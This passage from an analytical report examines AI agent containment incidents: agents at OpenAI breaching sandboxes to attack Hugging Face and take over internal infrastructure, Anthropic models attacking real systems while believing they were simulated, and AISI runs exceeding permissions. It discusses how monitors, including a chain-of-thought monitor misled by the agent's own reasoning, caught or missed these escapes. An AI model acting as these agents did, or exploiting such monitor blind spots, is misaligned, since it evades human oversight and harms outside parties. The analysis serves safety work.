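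A monitor's speed would have mattered in several of these cases. Anthropic's seven runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor running an hour behind could probably have cut many of them short. The attack on Hugging Face lasted more than two days. But a false tip takes a second to submit, so only a check before submission would have prevented it.

The September incident is the best evidence here for AI monitoring. Containment failed again, but OpenAI detected the failure in 15 minutes. This is a single case, and a model that gets online during training is probably easier to detect than one that hides its purpose. Still, detection time seems to have fallen from days to minutes largely because OpenAI ran monitors where it had run none before. In July, the monitors' limited coverage was a bigger weakness than their accuracy.

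Ordinary security tools also did better than one might expect. They produced all three of OpenAI's alerts in June and July and revealed AISI's problem too. These tools look for signs such as unusual traffic and changes in permissions, and they work whether or not anyone can follow the agent's reasoning. But they gave little indication of what the agents were trying to do, which may help explain why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue in June.

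### Testing the monitors on the same incidents

Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of its incidents to see whether they would have helped. Its new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The cybersecurity classifiers it supplies with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the monitor in Claude Code would have blocked two of them.

The after-the-fact monitors that read the chain of thought missed the most serious case, which involved Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the model's actions could not cause real harm. Anthropic's later experiments suggest that the reasoning was biased. When tested separately without the earlier context, the model was much more likely to recognise that the same evidence came from real systems. Access to an agent's reasoning usually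 helps a monitor, but here the monitor repeated the agent's mistake.

A monitor that read only network records would not have been misled in this way. A simpler alarm could have gone off at any outside connection from a supposedly offline test. Real isolation would have prevented the upload, and Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the partner's environments had been offline as intended.

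Tests on past incidents tend to favour the monitor, because developers already know which behaviour to look for and a recording can't show what the agent would have tried next if a monitor had refused its first attempt. There are also very few incidents to test on. A monitor that would stop only 37% of such incidents has a 5% chance of stopping three out of three. These limits also apply to Anthropic's statement in October that its new blocking tools had stopped all of the web cases.

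### Different lessons from the same cases

OpenAI's main security lesson is that no single control is fully reliable. In its technical report, it recommends several independent controls for each purpose, across prevention, detection and response, so that agents would have to defeat all of them. This fits what happened, since one shared server undermined the sandboxes and nobody stopped the run after the first alarm. But more layers would not have been enough if they had depended on the same server or the same on-call decision.

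Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* puts more weight on limits, arguing that companies should concentrate on what an agent can reach and what it has permission to do. It distinguishes OpenAI's case, in which capable agents found an unknown flaw, from Anthropic's, in which somebody had left the connection open. A checklist could have prevented Anthropic's incidents but would not have revealed the flaw in OpenAI's case. Giving OpenAI's agents a prepared set of packages instead of a live server would have removed that route.

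Verma (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology in December, after developers had hurried to tighten containment. She argued that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with what AI systems can do, and that nobody can contain or control what they can't see.

The second part of her argument is too strong if it means that containment always needs a monitor. A sandbox with no outside connection contains an agent whether or not anyone is watching. But people need to know that the connection is really absent. For months, Anthropic wrongly believed its models were offline, and OpenAI restarted its evaluations on a server that still had unknown flaws. The barrier itself may therefore be the most useful thing to monitor, and it is much easier to check than an agent's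 intentions. Both companies now use AI models to look for weaknesses in their own sandboxes, so better AI may strengthen containment as well as monitoring.

Observers also disagree about how serious the incidents were. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hindustan Times, called them "significant loss of control events" and pointed out that agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The article in Eurasia Review proposes a practical test of whether the responsible people can prevent, interrupt or contain an action in the time available. By that test, AISI kept control and OpenAI did not, at least for the harm to Hugging Face. The test has the advantage that nobody has to determine what the agents intended.

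### What so few cases can't settle

These incidents are a small and unusual sample. They are known because a barrier failed, somebody noticed, and a company or institute reported it. The sample leaves out cases where barriers held and harmful actions that nobody found, so it can't be used to estimate how often sandboxes fail or how often monitors catch harmful actions. Even the rate of six runs in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500, applies only to one company's cybersecurity tests.

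Most of the serious cases also came from tests with reduced safeguards, in which developers had told the models to attack something. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that giving agents the instructions and software from its commercial coding product could reduce their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its original level. An agent that handles parcel complaints is much less likely to attack another company than one told to break into computers. The October cases are more relevant to ordinary businesses because several came from routine use, but they caused little harm.

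Outsiders have had limited means of checking the companies' accounts. Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending a total of six days at OpenAI. They stated that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the report. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the June alert, the first repair of the server and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the events that reveal most about OpenAI's monitoring and response.

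The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would try to find out which safeguards were active, whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than its work at OpenAI. It runs for at least eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the incident periods.

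Anthropic's account shows why the extra time matters. In July it said its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after more experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what they had written.

None of the cases directly compares a good blocking monitor alone with the same monitor behind a barrier, and the complaints company needs that comparison before it lifts its restriction on email. AISI's test comes closest to relying on a monitor alone, since the internet connection was open and the institute relied on noticing trouble. It stopped the runs within an hour of detecting the transfers, but agents had already acted outside their permission in about 8% of the runs. A blocking monitor might have done better. Closing the connection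 would have prevented the online actions, but AISI would not have learned what it hoped to learn by leaving it open.
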